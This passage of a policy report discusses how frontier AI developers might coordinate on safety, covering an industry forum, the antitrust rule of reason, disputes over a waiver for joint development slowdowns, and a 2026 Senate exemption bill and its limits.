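This plan would make membership compulsory and put a regulator behind it, two of the things AI developers now lack. Small rule changes could take effect at once and be reviewed later, which would help the rules keep up with new models. But members would probably report fewer near misses to a Forum that could fine them, so a separate body should collect those reports. The FAA asked NASA to collect pilots' reports for the same reason.

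Critics fear that the leading companies would write rules that protect their lead. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's plans would create a cartel, with burdens only large, rich companies could bear. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to develop, so the cost of following safety rules would not keep many competitors out. That argument is convincing for a company trying to match OpenAI, but less so for one that adapts an open-weight model cheaply, if the rules cover it too. Size thresholds like the one in the FRONTIER Act would protect many smaller companies.

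Public directors could also restrain the large companies, although Nguyen and colleagues warn that these directors' interests can shift over time. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar industry money from influencing the standards. INPO has not needed such a rule, but it does not decide whether a company's competitors may sell their products.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as those to fix prices. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

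Sharing a safety lesson is usually fairly safe under this test. Competition is unlikely to suffer if a developer tells rivals about a jailbreak, a failed safeguard or a better way to contain an agent. Sharing information about prices, costs or future products is riskier. Agreeing to slow down is the riskiest, because it can look like an agreement to restrict output. In aviation, CAST's members agreed on safety equipment and training without agreeing to reduce flights.

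This distinction explains much of the apparent disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, which can both be right. Lehane said OpenAI needed no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei asked for a waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

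Companies may still hold back because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working together could attract the attention of antitrust regulators, and quotes Anthropic asking for official guidance. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could provide this guidance by confirming that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

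For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust specialists about the hardest case, in which rivals agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan in advance. One expert noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

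Political opponents of an exemption include Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the companies' request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and the Trump administration, which calls it "moat-digging", or building barriers against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks nevertheless introduced an exemption in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and help each other with serious AI risks, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure, theft by foreign powers and loss of control over a model. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model's development or release if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to do.

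The bill would require companies to act almost exclusively for safety or security, and to prove this if someone sued. A company that received information would need internal controls to stop staff from using it for other purposes. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

The protection for joint delays is still quite broad. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval, and the notice would not be public. The bill expressly excludes price fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts from its information-sharing provision, but it does not repeat this exclusion for agreements to delay. A court could still reject a delay that companies had agreed on largely for profit, but rivals would first have to find out about it.

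The exemption would bring welcome certainty to the exchange of incident reports, but it would remove only one of the obstacles. An injured person could still sue over an incident, and a state could still investigate it. The exemption might also not cover milder near misses that do not clearly threaten anyone's control over a model, although these can be the earliest sign of trouble.

Google and several AI safety groups endorsed the bill, according to Senator Adam Schiff's office (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, and in mid-September Claims Journal's source said that the Schiff and Banks proposal was part of it. Lawmakers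 were still negotiating the defence bill's contents at the start of December. If they leave the exemption out, the separate bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile, the Forum's members can continue to exchange safety information without an exemption, as they have since March 2025.
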